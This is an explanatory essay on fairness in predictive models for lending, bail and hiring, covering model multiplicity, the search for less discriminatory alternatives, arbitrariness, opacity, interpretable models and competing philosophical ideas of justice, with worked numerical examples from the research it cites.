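A developer chooses which features to use, which records to train on, what type of formula to fit and how long to train it. Other choices are often random, such as the starting weights and the order of the records in training. Both depend on a number called the *random seed*, and changing it can produce a different model from the same program and records. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) describes each of these choices as a fork that may lead to another, equally accurate model.

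If models predicted as well as the features allow, they would have to agree about almost everyone. Real models usually fall well short of that limit, so they can disagree more often. Sophisticated models can disagree more than simpler ones, because a flexible formula is more sensitive to small changes in training.

Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 300 in each group would repay. A lender trains two models, and each makes 100 mistakes in the 1,000 cases.

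| | Model 1: group A | Model 1: group B | Model 2: group A | Model 2: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 10 | 65 | 25 | 25 |
| Wrongly approved | 20 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| **All mistakes** | **30** | **70** | **50** | **50** |
| Approved | 310 (62%) | 240 (48%) | 300 (60%) | 300 (60%) |

Both models are 90% accurate. Model 1 has an impact ratio of 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold, and model 2 has a ratio of 1. A lender that trained only model 1 would not know that model 2 was possible.

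### The case for choosing the fairer model

Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue that a lender in this position can't defend model 1 by saying that accuracy requires it. US lawyers call an option like model 2 a *less discriminatory alternative*, a practice that serves the same business need with less disparate impact.

Applicants from group A might object that the switch raises the number of mistakes about them from 30 to 50. Black, Raghavan and Barocas cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim's answer that nobody is entitled to have one model chosen over an equally accurate one, so there is no correct baseline against which to measure group A's loss. This answer is easier to accept if the lender hasn't yet used either model.

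A developer who chooses a model only for its accuracy leaves the disparity between groups to chance. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that a model picked at random from a set of equally good ones may be significantly more discriminatory than the least discriminatory model in that set.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that firms should have to search for alternatives before they use a model with a disparate impact. Firms already train many candidate models and compare their accuracy, so measuring disparity as well adds little work. The paper also cites a search by an independent monitor of the lender Upstart, which found a model with less disparate impact and comparable performance. It concedes that large reductions aren't guaranteed,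 because when a model makes few mistakes, there are few to redistribute between groups.

### How lenders search

Most of the lending specialists whom Black and colleagues interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* described a method called *drop-one analysis*. The lender removes one feature, retrains the model, and records the new accuracy and disparity. It then puts the feature back and tries the next. The method requires few resources, but redundant encoding limits what it can achieve. One engineer called it an "old school method" that no longer works.

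A few firms do much more. They train thousands of models with different features and settings, keep those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original, and choose the one with the smallest disparity. Some lawyers are comfortable with this because the firms use demographic data only to compare finished models. Another firm gives its modellers a tool that estimates disparity but limits how often they can run it, because it fears that 150 runs would in effect give them access to applicants' race.

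A lender may not use a fairer model even after finding one. Executives can decide that the alternative isn't worth the cost and accept the legal risk. One engineer said that many institutions want a "credible performance" of a search to satisfy the regulator.

### How much a search gains

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about four million models on public income, employment and mortgage data. The gap in selection rates between white and other applicants often differed by about 20% between the most and least even-handed models, while their accuracy usually differed by less than 5%.

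These are the extremes among 225,000 models trained for each combination of dataset and method, so a lender shouldn't expect to gain that much. The researchers trained the models on 45 samples of only 3,000 people each, and they expect models to vary less when a lender trains them on hundreds of thousands of records.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a situation closer to a lender's. They sampled up to 100 candidate models, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of records, and measured its gap again on people whose records had not been used in the search. On the Adult census data, the gap fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions, 1.7 points for weighted sums like the call centre's model, and 1 point or less for *random forests*, which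 combine many trees. The random forests also became slightly more useful to the firm, while the weighted sums became less useful.

On the German credit data, the search produced no statistically significant improvement. The dataset is much smaller, and the initial gap was tiny. The model that looked best during the search was also the best on new people in only 0.4% to 1.8% of attempts. Picking one of the 100 models at random would succeed 1% of the time, so the search was almost no help in choosing a model.

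Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) also doubt that multiplicity will bring the benefits expected of it. They focus on who receives a scarce resource rather than on the models. If 25 qualified people apply for ten places, there are about 3.3 million equally good ways to fill them, but a search through 5,000 models can consider at most 5,000 of them.

### When to stop searching

A lender can always train one more model, and sceptics object that a duty to search would never end. Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule. The expected gain from another model is the chance that it beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The improvement can't be larger than the gap that remains. As for the chance, they prove that after t models (for t above 1) it is at most:

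1 − [(t − 1) / α + 1]^(−1 / (t − 1))

Here α is the accepted risk that this limit fails at some point in the search. Suppose α is 5% and the best of 100 models still has a gap of 5 percentage points. The formula gives 7.4%, so the next model will reduce the gap by at most 0.37 points on average. If the gap were still 5 points after 1,000 models, this limit would be below 0.05 points. The lender stops when the possible gain is no longer worth the cost of training.

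In the experiments, the true gain per model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models. Each model cost about $0.00004 to train, though large commercial models cost far more.

The guarantee applies only to rerunning one fixed training procedure. A lender that changed only the random seed could soon show that trying more seeds was pointless, even if a different set of features would have halved the gap between groups. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) therefore recommends comparing different families of models as well as variants within one family.

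Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a less discriminatory model exists is *NP-hard* in general, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Lenders might also argue, then, that the search is computationally infeasible. But the same paper shows that a firm with full information about the population can efficiently get very close to the least discriminatory model. If the law counts only alternatives that are better by some minimum margin, the difficulty of finding the very best one is a weak excuse for not searching.

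Different base rates don't usually make a trade-off unavoidable either. Suppose 300 of 500 people in one group would repay a loan, and 200 of 500 in the other. A perfect model would approve 60% and 40%. Equalising those rates takes at least 100 wrong decisions, which lowers accuracy to at most 90%. For any model that is less than 90% accurate, some other set of decisions is at least as accurate and has no gap. The lender may not have the features needed to make those decisions, but it can't rule them out from the base rates alone.

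### What counts as equally good

A claimant who proposes an alternative model in court has to show that it would work, and past data alone can't establish that. Laufer and colleagues give an absurd example: a rule that memorises the firm's old records, selects everyone in them who turned out well, and also selects every recent applicant. It is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity on the new ones, but is useless for future applicants. Researchers normally catch such rules by testing them on unseen data, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides may have seen all the available data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must ask whether a model can reasonably be expected to perform well, which no formula can settle.

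A firm may also choose between two models that look identical during development, then learn from data on later applicants that the one it rejected was fairer. Even on the Adult data, where the search worked, it passed over the best candidate in 27% to 70% of attempts. A rule that punished firms for rejecting a model that later proved fairer would therefore also punish firms that had searched honestly.

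Outsiders have a harder time finding a fairer model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that the straightforward methods require the trained model or a large part of its training data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* offers a statistical test of whether a better alternative exists, and the test allows for the limited data a regulator would have.

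The parties may also disagree about what the business needs. In the loan example, model 2 wrongly approves 50 people and model 1 only 25. If each repaid loan earns $100 and each default costs $500, model 1 earns $40,000 and model 2 earns $30,000, so the lender has a reason to prefer model 1 even though the two are equally accurate. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) reports that creditworthiness is the only business objective US courts have accepted to justify disparities in lending. On that view, the lender could defend choosing model 1 by citing model 2's extra defaults, but probably not by citing profit from other sources.

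According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), courts and regulators have variously asked for alternatives that are "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or able to "serve the same purpose". The paper raises the possibility of a fixed exchange rate, such as two points less disparity for each point of accuracy lost. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that several companies accept no loss of accuracy, and Sharma notes the argument that a lender may reject any less accurate alternative because it fails to meet the business objective.

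### When a decision depends on chance

Multiplicity also means that some people's outcomes depend on which of the equally good models the developer happened to train. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often this happens. They trained 101 models in the same way, each on a different random resample of the training records, and compared the predictions for each person. If B₀ of the B models predict one outcome and B₁ the other, the chance that two of them agree is:

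self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

This measure is 1 if all the models agree. If 90 models predict that a defendant will reoffend and 11 predict that he won't, the measure is 0.80. A split of 51 to 50 gives about 0.5, the same as tossing coins.

For random forests trained on the COMPAS data, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, which means their predictions were essentially arbitrary. These predictions were equally arbitrary for both racial groups, so comparing the groups would not have revealed the problem. On the Adult data, predictions were less arbitrary overall, but they were more arbitrary for men than for women.

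*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varied the randomness within training, such as the order of the records. In some tests, up to about half of the predictions differed among models of similar accuracy. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that developers can get a good estimate of this disagreement by retraining a small set of models, provided that they vary both the data and the training settings.

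*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research in which imposing a fairness measure on groups made individual decisions more arbitrary. A lender could narrow the disparity between groups while making more applicants' results depend on the random seed used in training.

The disparity between groups in a single model may be partly due to chance. Cooper and colleagues found that each group's error rate differed radically between models trained for the same task. An engineer who trains one model before a correction and one after it could mistake that variation for an effect of the correction.

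Their remedy is to use the models' majority prediction, and to make no prediction when too many models disagree. With a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, at least 87 of the 101 models must agree. A second version replaces each of the 101 models with the majority vote of many models. These majority votes agree with each other more often, so fewer people are left without a prediction.

| Data and error measured | Average single model | Vote of single models | Vote of combined models |
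|---|---|---|---|
| New York mortgages: miss rate, Hispanic / non-Hispanic | 10.1% / 9.4% | 3.3% / 2.2% | 8.0% / 5.8% |
| COMPAS: false positive rate, non-white / white | 14.7% / 12.6% | 11.4% / 8.4% | 12.9% / 11.1% |
| Adult: miss rate, men / women | 11.6% / 5.3% | 7.6% / 3.5% | 10.7% / 4.9% |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the standard datasets in fairness research are close to fair once arbitrariness is taken into account, with Adult as one of two exceptions. The table supports a narrower claim. Voting reduced errors for every group, but it widened the gap in the mortgage data, and in the COMPAS data one version widened it and the other narrowed it. In both cases, the gap was already small for the average single model. The stronger lesson is that larger gaps reported from one or a few models may not be typical. (Cooper and colleagues trained their own models on the COMPAS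 data, so their result doesn't refute what ProPublica found about the commercial tool's scores.)

Some of the improvement comes from leaving out the hardest cases. On the Adult data, single models were wrong about 17% of people, and the simpler vote was wrong about 8% of those it made predictions for. Among the people it left out, the error rate would have been close to 40%. On the COMPAS data, the simpler vote with random forests would leave out almost half the defendants, and a court would have to decide their cases some other way.

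## Is technical complexity the real obstacle, or are secrecy and neglect?

A lender that finds a fairer model may still decide not to use it, and that is not a technical problem. Some critics argue that organisations often choose to keep their systems opaque, or never check them, and then blame technical complexity.

### The case that opacity is deliberate

The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) give the fullest recent version of this argument in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests and is hard to supervise. Here the public is the principal, and agencies, employers and lenders are its agents because the law requires them to make certain decisions without discriminating.

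An agent may put little effort into a model if nobody can tell how good it could have been. It may also focus on avoiding the mistakes that attract blame. For example, a released defendant who reoffends makes the news, while a harmless one kept in jail does not. Secrecy lets the agent avoid questions about either mistake. The agent also chooses the type of model, so it can pick an opaque one where a readable one would perform nearly as well.

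Besides citing complexity, organisations usually defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a system they understood. Cofone and Strandburg reply that gaming is possible only if the model relies on imperfect proxies that people can easily change without becoming more deserving. Nobody can change their age or criminal record, and an applicant who takes a software course to raise their score has become a better applicant.

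The other justification for secrecy is protecting trade secrets. A government that commissions its own system has normally paid for the development in the contract, so the vendor doesn't need secrecy to recover its costs. Vendors that develop systems commercially have a better case, but their secrets can last unusually long because a competitor can't buy the system and take it apart like a machine. To work out how it operates, the competitor would need thousands of its decisions about different people, which it can't collect.

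Cofone and Strandburg propose that organisations start by publishing outcomes and error rates for each group, which reveal nothing about a model's features or weights. An organisation with a large disparity between groups would then have to justify it or disclose more.

An obvious objection to a duty to publish error rates is that the rates are often unknown. Supporters of this duty answer that an organisation that can't estimate them for an important system has already failed a minimum standard, and that anyone can count outcomes without knowing which decisions were right. The duty would also make organisations collect the missing data.

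These figures would help detect many disparities, but they would probably have missed the bias in the American health-care tool, which looked fair when judged against spending. Publishing the label would have been more useful in that case. Cofone and Strandburg think companies can usually disclose their labels safely too.

De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, is more cautious about disclosure than Cofone and Strandburg. He would give full information only to oversight bodies, because publishing it could expose personal data, help people game the system and erode companies' competitive edge. The two positions overlap, since Cofone and Strandburg also want different audiences to receive different information.

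### Is any system truly inscrutable?

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues more broadly that people can scrutinize a system without following every calculation. They can ask why someone judged it fit for its purpose, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how anyone checked the results. They can also study its inputs, outputs and effects.

If a lender's model learned that well-dressed borrowers repay more often, Kroll would want a reviewer to reject it, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. He considers it malpractice for a developer to skip such checks, and points out that aircraft makers give robust safety guarantees even though aircraft are complex too.

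The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can specify how a wing flap must respond when the pilot moves a control, but nobody can write an equivalent requirement for fairness without first choosing between conflicting measures. Kroll accepts that such choices can be political. He also concedes that software analysis has mathematical limits and that no audit is guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanism.

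Research on language models gives a stronger reason for doubt. Karvonen and Marks had complete access to four models, so secrecy was not an obstacle. They removed most of the racial gap in the models' hiring decisions but could not establish why the models had connected race with the decision. Kroll could fairly respond that an employer can test a model and reject it without knowing this.

### Would a simpler model do the job?

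In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build readable models from the start. Her main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company published it, so the obstacle is secrecy.

That secrecy also made the bias harder to locate. ProPublica could measure the disparity in COMPAS's errors, but to study its cause it had to fit its own formula to the scores. That formula depended on race, but Rudin argues that COMPAS itself may not, except through race's links with age and criminal history.

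Her alternative predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of three rules applies:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this model is about as accurate as COMPAS. A computer found the rules by making the following sum as small as possible:

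share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by more than one percentage point. A short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If they mistype 1% of answers at random, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

Anyone can see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women, and a defendant's lawyer could challenge it. But the rules predict arrests, so they carry over any bias in whom the police arrest. Being able to read the rules makes it easier to locate bias in the formula, but not bias in the arrest data used as the label. Amsterdam's model failed even though it was also readable.

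Rudin thinks black-box models persist partly because nobody can charge much for a model that consists of three rules, and because the vendor doesn't suffer when a score is wrong. She suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require vendors to report how well readable models do on the same task. She admits that readable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack the staff to build them.

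### Do readable models lose accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least as a general rule for data with meaningful features. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, they found errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did.

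Other evidence is mixed. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which readable models were only slightly less accurate. It also describes a public policy study that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain.

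*XNNTab* (2025) reports a less favourable comparison across seven datasets. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, beat both a weighted sum and a single decision tree on all seven. On a scale from 0 to 1, its lead over the better of the two was only about 0.015 on two datasets, but 0.19 on another. The paper's own model, a neural network designed to be interpretable, came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven. However, its designers hoped it would do well, and it is harder to read than three rules.

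A vendor that tries one readable model and finds it inaccurate has not shown that it needs a black box, because another readable model might be more accurate. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods across 216 datasets. On yes-or-no predictions, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which method would do best. However, methods that search for very small models took significantly longer to train.

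These comparisons mostly concern the tables of recorded facts that many lenders and agencies use. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* makes the related point that opacity may be overestimated because many decision systems use simple models. That is less reassuring now that employers screen CVs with language models, which have no three-rule equivalent.

### Are people easier to examine?

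The alternative to a model is often a human decision-maker, whose reasons are also hidden. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A manager who rejects a woman may not know why, or may lie about it, and can't reassess her CV under a man's name as if seeing it for the first time. An investigator can run a model again on the same CV with the name changed. Researchers needed about 83,000 fictitious applications to study human recruiters, whereas pymetrics could rerun its models on past applicants.

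This advantage exists only if the organisation keeps the training data and the inputs to each decision, records what it trained the model to predict, and lets an investigator run the model.

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often organisations meet these conditions, but the known cases are discouraging. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes investigations in several European countries. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. In some investigations, the journalists fought for over a year to obtain code and data.

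Even Amsterdam, despite its openness, couldn't recreate its original split of training and test records. Kroll attributes this sort of failure to poor engineering, because developers can make any computer system's steps repeatable. Journalists chose these cases, so they may not be typical.

Investigators can also study human decisions statistically. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of unjustified disparity that works for both people and algorithms. It captures whether members of one group do better than similarly qualified members of another, whatever the decision-maker intended.

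Suppose a manager rejects everyone with a career gap, although gaps make no difference to the work. If 45 of 50 women and 5 of 50 men have gaps, the manager rejects 90% of the women and 10% of the men. Comparing women and men with the same career-gap status shows no difference in rejection rates, while comparing equally suitable women and men shows a difference of 80 percentage points. But to make the second comparison, the analyst has to know who was suitable, so skewed labels and unseen outcomes cause the same problems as in tests of a model.

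### What stops practitioners

Many people who build these systems want to check them for bias. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein et al., 2019) reports on interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of 267. Teams often had no demographic data about individuals and often discovered serious problems only after releasing a product. Researchers at the time were mostly designing debiasing algorithms, while practitioners wanted more help collecting data.

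Sometimes the organisation creates the shortage itself. The lenders in Black and colleagues' interviews, for example, kept demographic data from their model builders. Lack of time may be another obstacle. Kroll notes that popular ways of developing software, which release an early version and improve it in quick rounds, favour the most obvious requirements. They leave little time for important requirements that affect only a few users, so developers can easily neglect a high error rate in a small group.

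Free software for measuring and reducing bias exists, but developers struggle to use it. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 public projects that used such tools and 4,212 posts about problems with them. Developers were unsure what fairness meant in their situation, which method to choose and how to check that it had worked. They also ran into ordinary bugs and installation problems. These developers had already looked for a tool, so the average developer probably knows less.

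### What access and goodwill would change

Suppose every organisation opened its systems to investigators and sincerely wanted to remove bias. Some of the obstacles would disappear, but others would not.

| Obstacle | With full access and goodwill |
|---|---|
| The features, label or formula are secret | Disappears |
| Nobody has tested the system | Disappears |
| Some stages keep no records | Disappears for future decisions, but not for past ones |
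| Builders can't see demographic data | Shrinks, depending on the law and on whether people state their race |
| Developers don't know how to use the tools | Shrinks with training and time |
| Nobody knows how rejected people would have done | Remains, unless the organisation accepts some of them as a test |
| A group is too small for a reliable test | Remains until more data arrives |
| Wrong labels and missing people could explain the same records | Remains without outside knowledge |
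| Measures of fairness conflict | Remains when base rates differ |
| A large neural network behaves in ways nobody can explain | Remains for now |

Secrecy and neglect mainly prevent people from detecting a disparity, and the critics are right that organisations could do far more about that with existing methods. Finding the cause and correcting it would often still be hard. But most of the obstacles come from missing information or conflicting aims, and would also affect a three-rule model or a panel of managers. Only the last obstacle depends directly on the model's complexity, and it matters more as organisations hand decisions to language models.

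## What does justice require when a system's errors fall unequally?

An organisation that wanted to be fair and opened its system to every investigator would still have to decide which disparities are wrong. To do that, it would need some idea of what makes unequal treatment wrong.

Many philosophers think discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's mental state, such as contempt for a group. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, points out that this account fits algorithms badly, because a model can't feel contempt. The account still applies to a developer who deliberately builds in a prejudice or negligently ignores a disparity.

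On another account, discrimination is wrong because it judges people by generalisations about a group instead of as individuals. This objection would apply to every model, since a model gives the same answer for any two people with the same features, but it would also apply to most human selection. An employer who stops rejecting smokers and instead gives everyone a skills test is still generalising, though more accurately, from test scores to performance at work.

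Binns concludes that "fairness" in machine learning is a placeholder for several ideas about equality that philosophers have long debated.

### The idea of justice behind each measure

| What must be equal | Idea of justice | A case where it seems right |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates of groups | Equal shares | Searches at airports |
| Error rates of groups | Equal chances for people who merit the same result | Loans to people who would repay |
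| Decisions about similar people | Treating like cases alike | Two applicants with the same skills |
| Results, apart from the effects of people's own choices | Compensation for bad luck | Bail scores that count a defendant's neighbourhood |

The right idea of fairness may depend on the area of life, or what the philosopher Michael Walzer called a "sphere of justice". Most people accept a test for a job but not for the right to vote, even if everyone has an equal opportunity to take it. Binns suggests that equal opportunity may suit hiring and insurance, while airports may need to search all groups at the same rate. Searching one group more often damages social solidarity, even if the groups differ in risk.

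*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) distinguishes formal, substantive and luck-egalitarian versions of equal opportunity. Roughly, the formal version requires an employer to judge applicants only by their relevant qualifications, and the substantive version also requires that applicants have had a fair chance to acquire those qualifications.

*Luck egalitarians* accept inequalities that result from people's choices but not those that result from luck. COMPAS did not use race, but it used facts such as whether a defendant's family or neighbourhood had high rates of crime. A luck egalitarian would object to using these facts even if they were unrelated to race, because nobody chooses their family.

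Critics reply that some choices deserve protection too. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected that luck egalitarianism would abandon people who give up paid work to care for a relative. Similarly, someone might stay in a high-crime neighbourhood to improve it. A model with data on such choices would rarely have data on the reasons for them.

Different philosophies can support the same fairness measure. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that both luck egalitarianism and the principle of treating like cases alike can support measures for individuals or for groups. Which measure they support depends largely on who counts as alike. If an applicant to the call centre spent three years caring for a parent, the employer could compare her with people who have three more years of work experience, or with people who have the same ability.

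Ferrara proposes a way to test directly for equal treatment. A model might score women higher on one feature and lower on another, so that women and men are selected at the same rate. The test therefore uses Shapley values to calculate how much each feature contributes to each person's score, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently.

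The test can catch biases that cancel out in the totals. But if one group types faster on average, the credits for typing will also help reveal group membership, even if the employer applies the same rule to everyone. Somebody still has to judge whether typing speed is a fair reason to prefer one applicant over another.

### Why choosing a measure is a moral decision

When groups have different base rates, several fairness measures can be proven to conflict, but the proof doesn't settle which one to give up. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) examines moral arguments about equal error rates and *calibration*, which requires that people with the same risk score have the predicted outcome equally often, whatever their group. The arguments on both sides rely on a premise about how the scores affect people's welfare, which can't be derived from the scores alone.

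Even comparing how many innocent people are jailed in each group requires choosing a denominator. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a disparity can look serious as a share of prisoners but minor as a share of innocent people.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that the social context has to determine which errors matter most. If CV-screening software wrongly rejects someone, that person's application is over, whereas if it wrongly accepts someone, the employer holds an extra interview. In criminal justice, the error that matters most may be wrongly classing someone as dangerous, because it keeps that person locked up.

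Sometimes a calculation can at least show the size of the trade-off. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) simulates a city that gives people free rides to court so that they don't miss a hearing and face arrest. Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $10,000, the city can get 730 more people to court if it maximises attendance, and about 30% of the rides then go to Black residents. If it wants half the rides to go to Black residents, that number falls to 710.

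The more even split leads to 20 more missed hearings. A council could reasonably accept or reject that tradeoff, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say that neither choice is uniquely correct.

### When equality makes people worse off

In other cases, equalising a measure seems to help nobody. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also studied diabetes screening, using health survey data on 18,000 American adults. Earlier research suggests that screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. Because risk differs between groups, that threshold selects 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients.

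A clinic could equalise these rates by screening the riskiest 85% of each group. It would then screen white patients with a risk above about 1%, some of whom would lose more than they gained. It would also turn away Asian patients with a risk below about 2.5%, many of whom would have benefited. Equalising the share of diabetics who go unscreened leads to similar thresholds, 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients.

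Ignoring race also does harm here. A model that leaves race out underestimates Asian patients' risk, and nearly 14% of them would miss a screening they would be expected to benefit from. About 9% of white patients would have an unnecessary one.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, make the same argument about bail. Suppose that preventing a violent crime is worth b, detaining a defendant costs society c, and the defendant will commit such a crime with probability r if released. Detention is worthwhile on average if r × b is at least c, so the threshold is:

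r = c / b

If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one crime, the threshold is 25%. In the data from Broward County, Florida, applying it to everyone gives Black defendants a higher false positive rate, because more of them have a high estimated risk. Equalising the rates would take thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper attaches these two figures to the opposite groups, but its argument only works this way round.)

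White defendants with a 20% risk would then go to jail even though detaining them would do more harm than it prevented. Black defendants with a 28% risk would go free, and any crimes they committed would mostly harm people in their own communities.

A court could also equalise the false positive rates by making the predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged high-risk and low-risk Black defendants into larger and larger groups and gave everyone in a group its average risk. By the time the rates were equal, the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A court using these predictions would detain Black defendants largely by chance rather than because they were the most dangerous.

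The false positive rate can improve while a community's situation gets worse. Suppose 1,000 Black defendants would not reoffend if released, and a court detains 200 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. The police then start arresting Black residents for minor drug offences. This brings in another 1,000 people who would not reoffend, and the court releases them all before trial. The false positive rate falls to 10%, although no one is better off and 1,000 more people have been arrested.

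Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. They would let these estimates take sex into account, because women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffend about as often as men with a score of five. A court that treats a woman's seven the same as a man's seven is too harsh on the woman. A 2023 revision by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues finds that common definitions of fairness typically lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that another policy would serve all the goals under consideration better.

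The argument is strongest in medicine, where the patient who bears the burden of a screening also gets the benefit. In bail decisions, by contrast, a Black defendant with a risk of 28% is personally better off if the court uses the higher threshold, so the claim that both groups lose depends on counting harm to the rest of the community. The argument also assumes that detention harms everyone equally and that the risk estimates are accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that both assumptions can fail and that arrests are an imperfect record of crime. The 25% threshold is also a moral choice, because someone has to decide how many people it is acceptable to jail to prevent one crime.

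Calibration doesn't guarantee fairness either. Suppose Black and white residents of the same neighbourhood repay loans equally often, but Black residents are more likely to live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. If a bank scores people only by neighbourhood, its scores will be perfectly calibrated, yet it can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants whose incomes and credit histories it chose to ignore.

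More recently, Baumann also found cases where constraints meant to improve fairness made some subgroups significantly worse off. An organisation that imposes such a constraint should therefore check who gains and who loses, as well as whether the gap between groups has closed.

### A fair model in an unjust practice

Conversely, a model can meet its fairness measure, and harm nobody by doing so, while the practice it serves is still unjust. In an invented example, 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a mortgage. Members of group B earn less because employers pay badly for the work they mostly do. They also have less family wealth because earlier lenders refused their grandparents. As a result, fewer people in group B than in group A could keep up the payments.

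| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 400 |
| Would repay, but refused by the model | 80 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| Would not repay, but approved | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Approved in total | 740 | 420 |
| Would repay, and win an appeal | 50 | 10 |
| Would repay, but still refused | 30 (3.75%) | 30 (7.5%) |

Each of the model's two error rates is the same for both groups, so it passes the fairness test, but the lender approves 74% of group A and 42% of group B. The people it refuses keep paying rent, build up no property wealth and have less to pass on to their children, whom the next model will then rate as poor risks.

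Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, uses another loan case to argue that a system can satisfy its fairness measure and still leave this kind of injustice in place. Kasirzadeh draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, for whom a *structural injustice* exists when the ordinary actions of many people, most of them following accepted rules, combine to put some groups at systematic risk of deprivation or domination while giving others more opportunities. In the mortgage example, the employers, landlords and lender all followed the rules.

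*Where fairness fails* (Hoffmann, 2019) points out that better-off people are more likely to have the time and money to contest a wrong decision. The last two rows of the table illustrate this. After appeals, a creditworthy applicant from group B is twice as likely as one from group A to be left without a mortgage. The model's error rates were the same for both groups, so an audit of the model alone would miss this difference.

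Hoffmann also criticises the search for a single culprit. American discrimination law has often required victims to identify a blameworthy person and link that person's conduct to a specific harm, a requirement that prevents the law from addressing wider social causes. In Hoffmann's view, researchers who trace discrimination to "bad data" or "bad algorithms" repeat the mistake by blaming a single component instead of a person.

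This is a serious challenge to the whole project of locating bias, but the American health-care tool suggests it is only partly right. The tool's cost label was a bad component, and replacing it could help sick people. But the repair did not address why Black patients were receiving less care than equally ill white patients.

Selbst and colleagues trace such blind spots to *abstraction*, the programmer's habit of describing a system only by its inputs and outputs. They describe five traps:

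- *Framing*: engineers test the model but leave out the people who use it. A guarantee about a bail score may not hold if judges follow the score for some defendants and override it for others.
- *Portability*: they reuse a tool in a setting where its assumptions about fairness don't hold, such as a different court district.
- *Formalism*: they treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness.
- *Ripple effects*: they overlook how the tool changes its surroundings. A score for the risk of reoffending may lead judges to focus on keeping dangerous people off the streets and give less thought to rehabilitation.
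- *Solutionism*: they never ask whether the problem calls for software at all.

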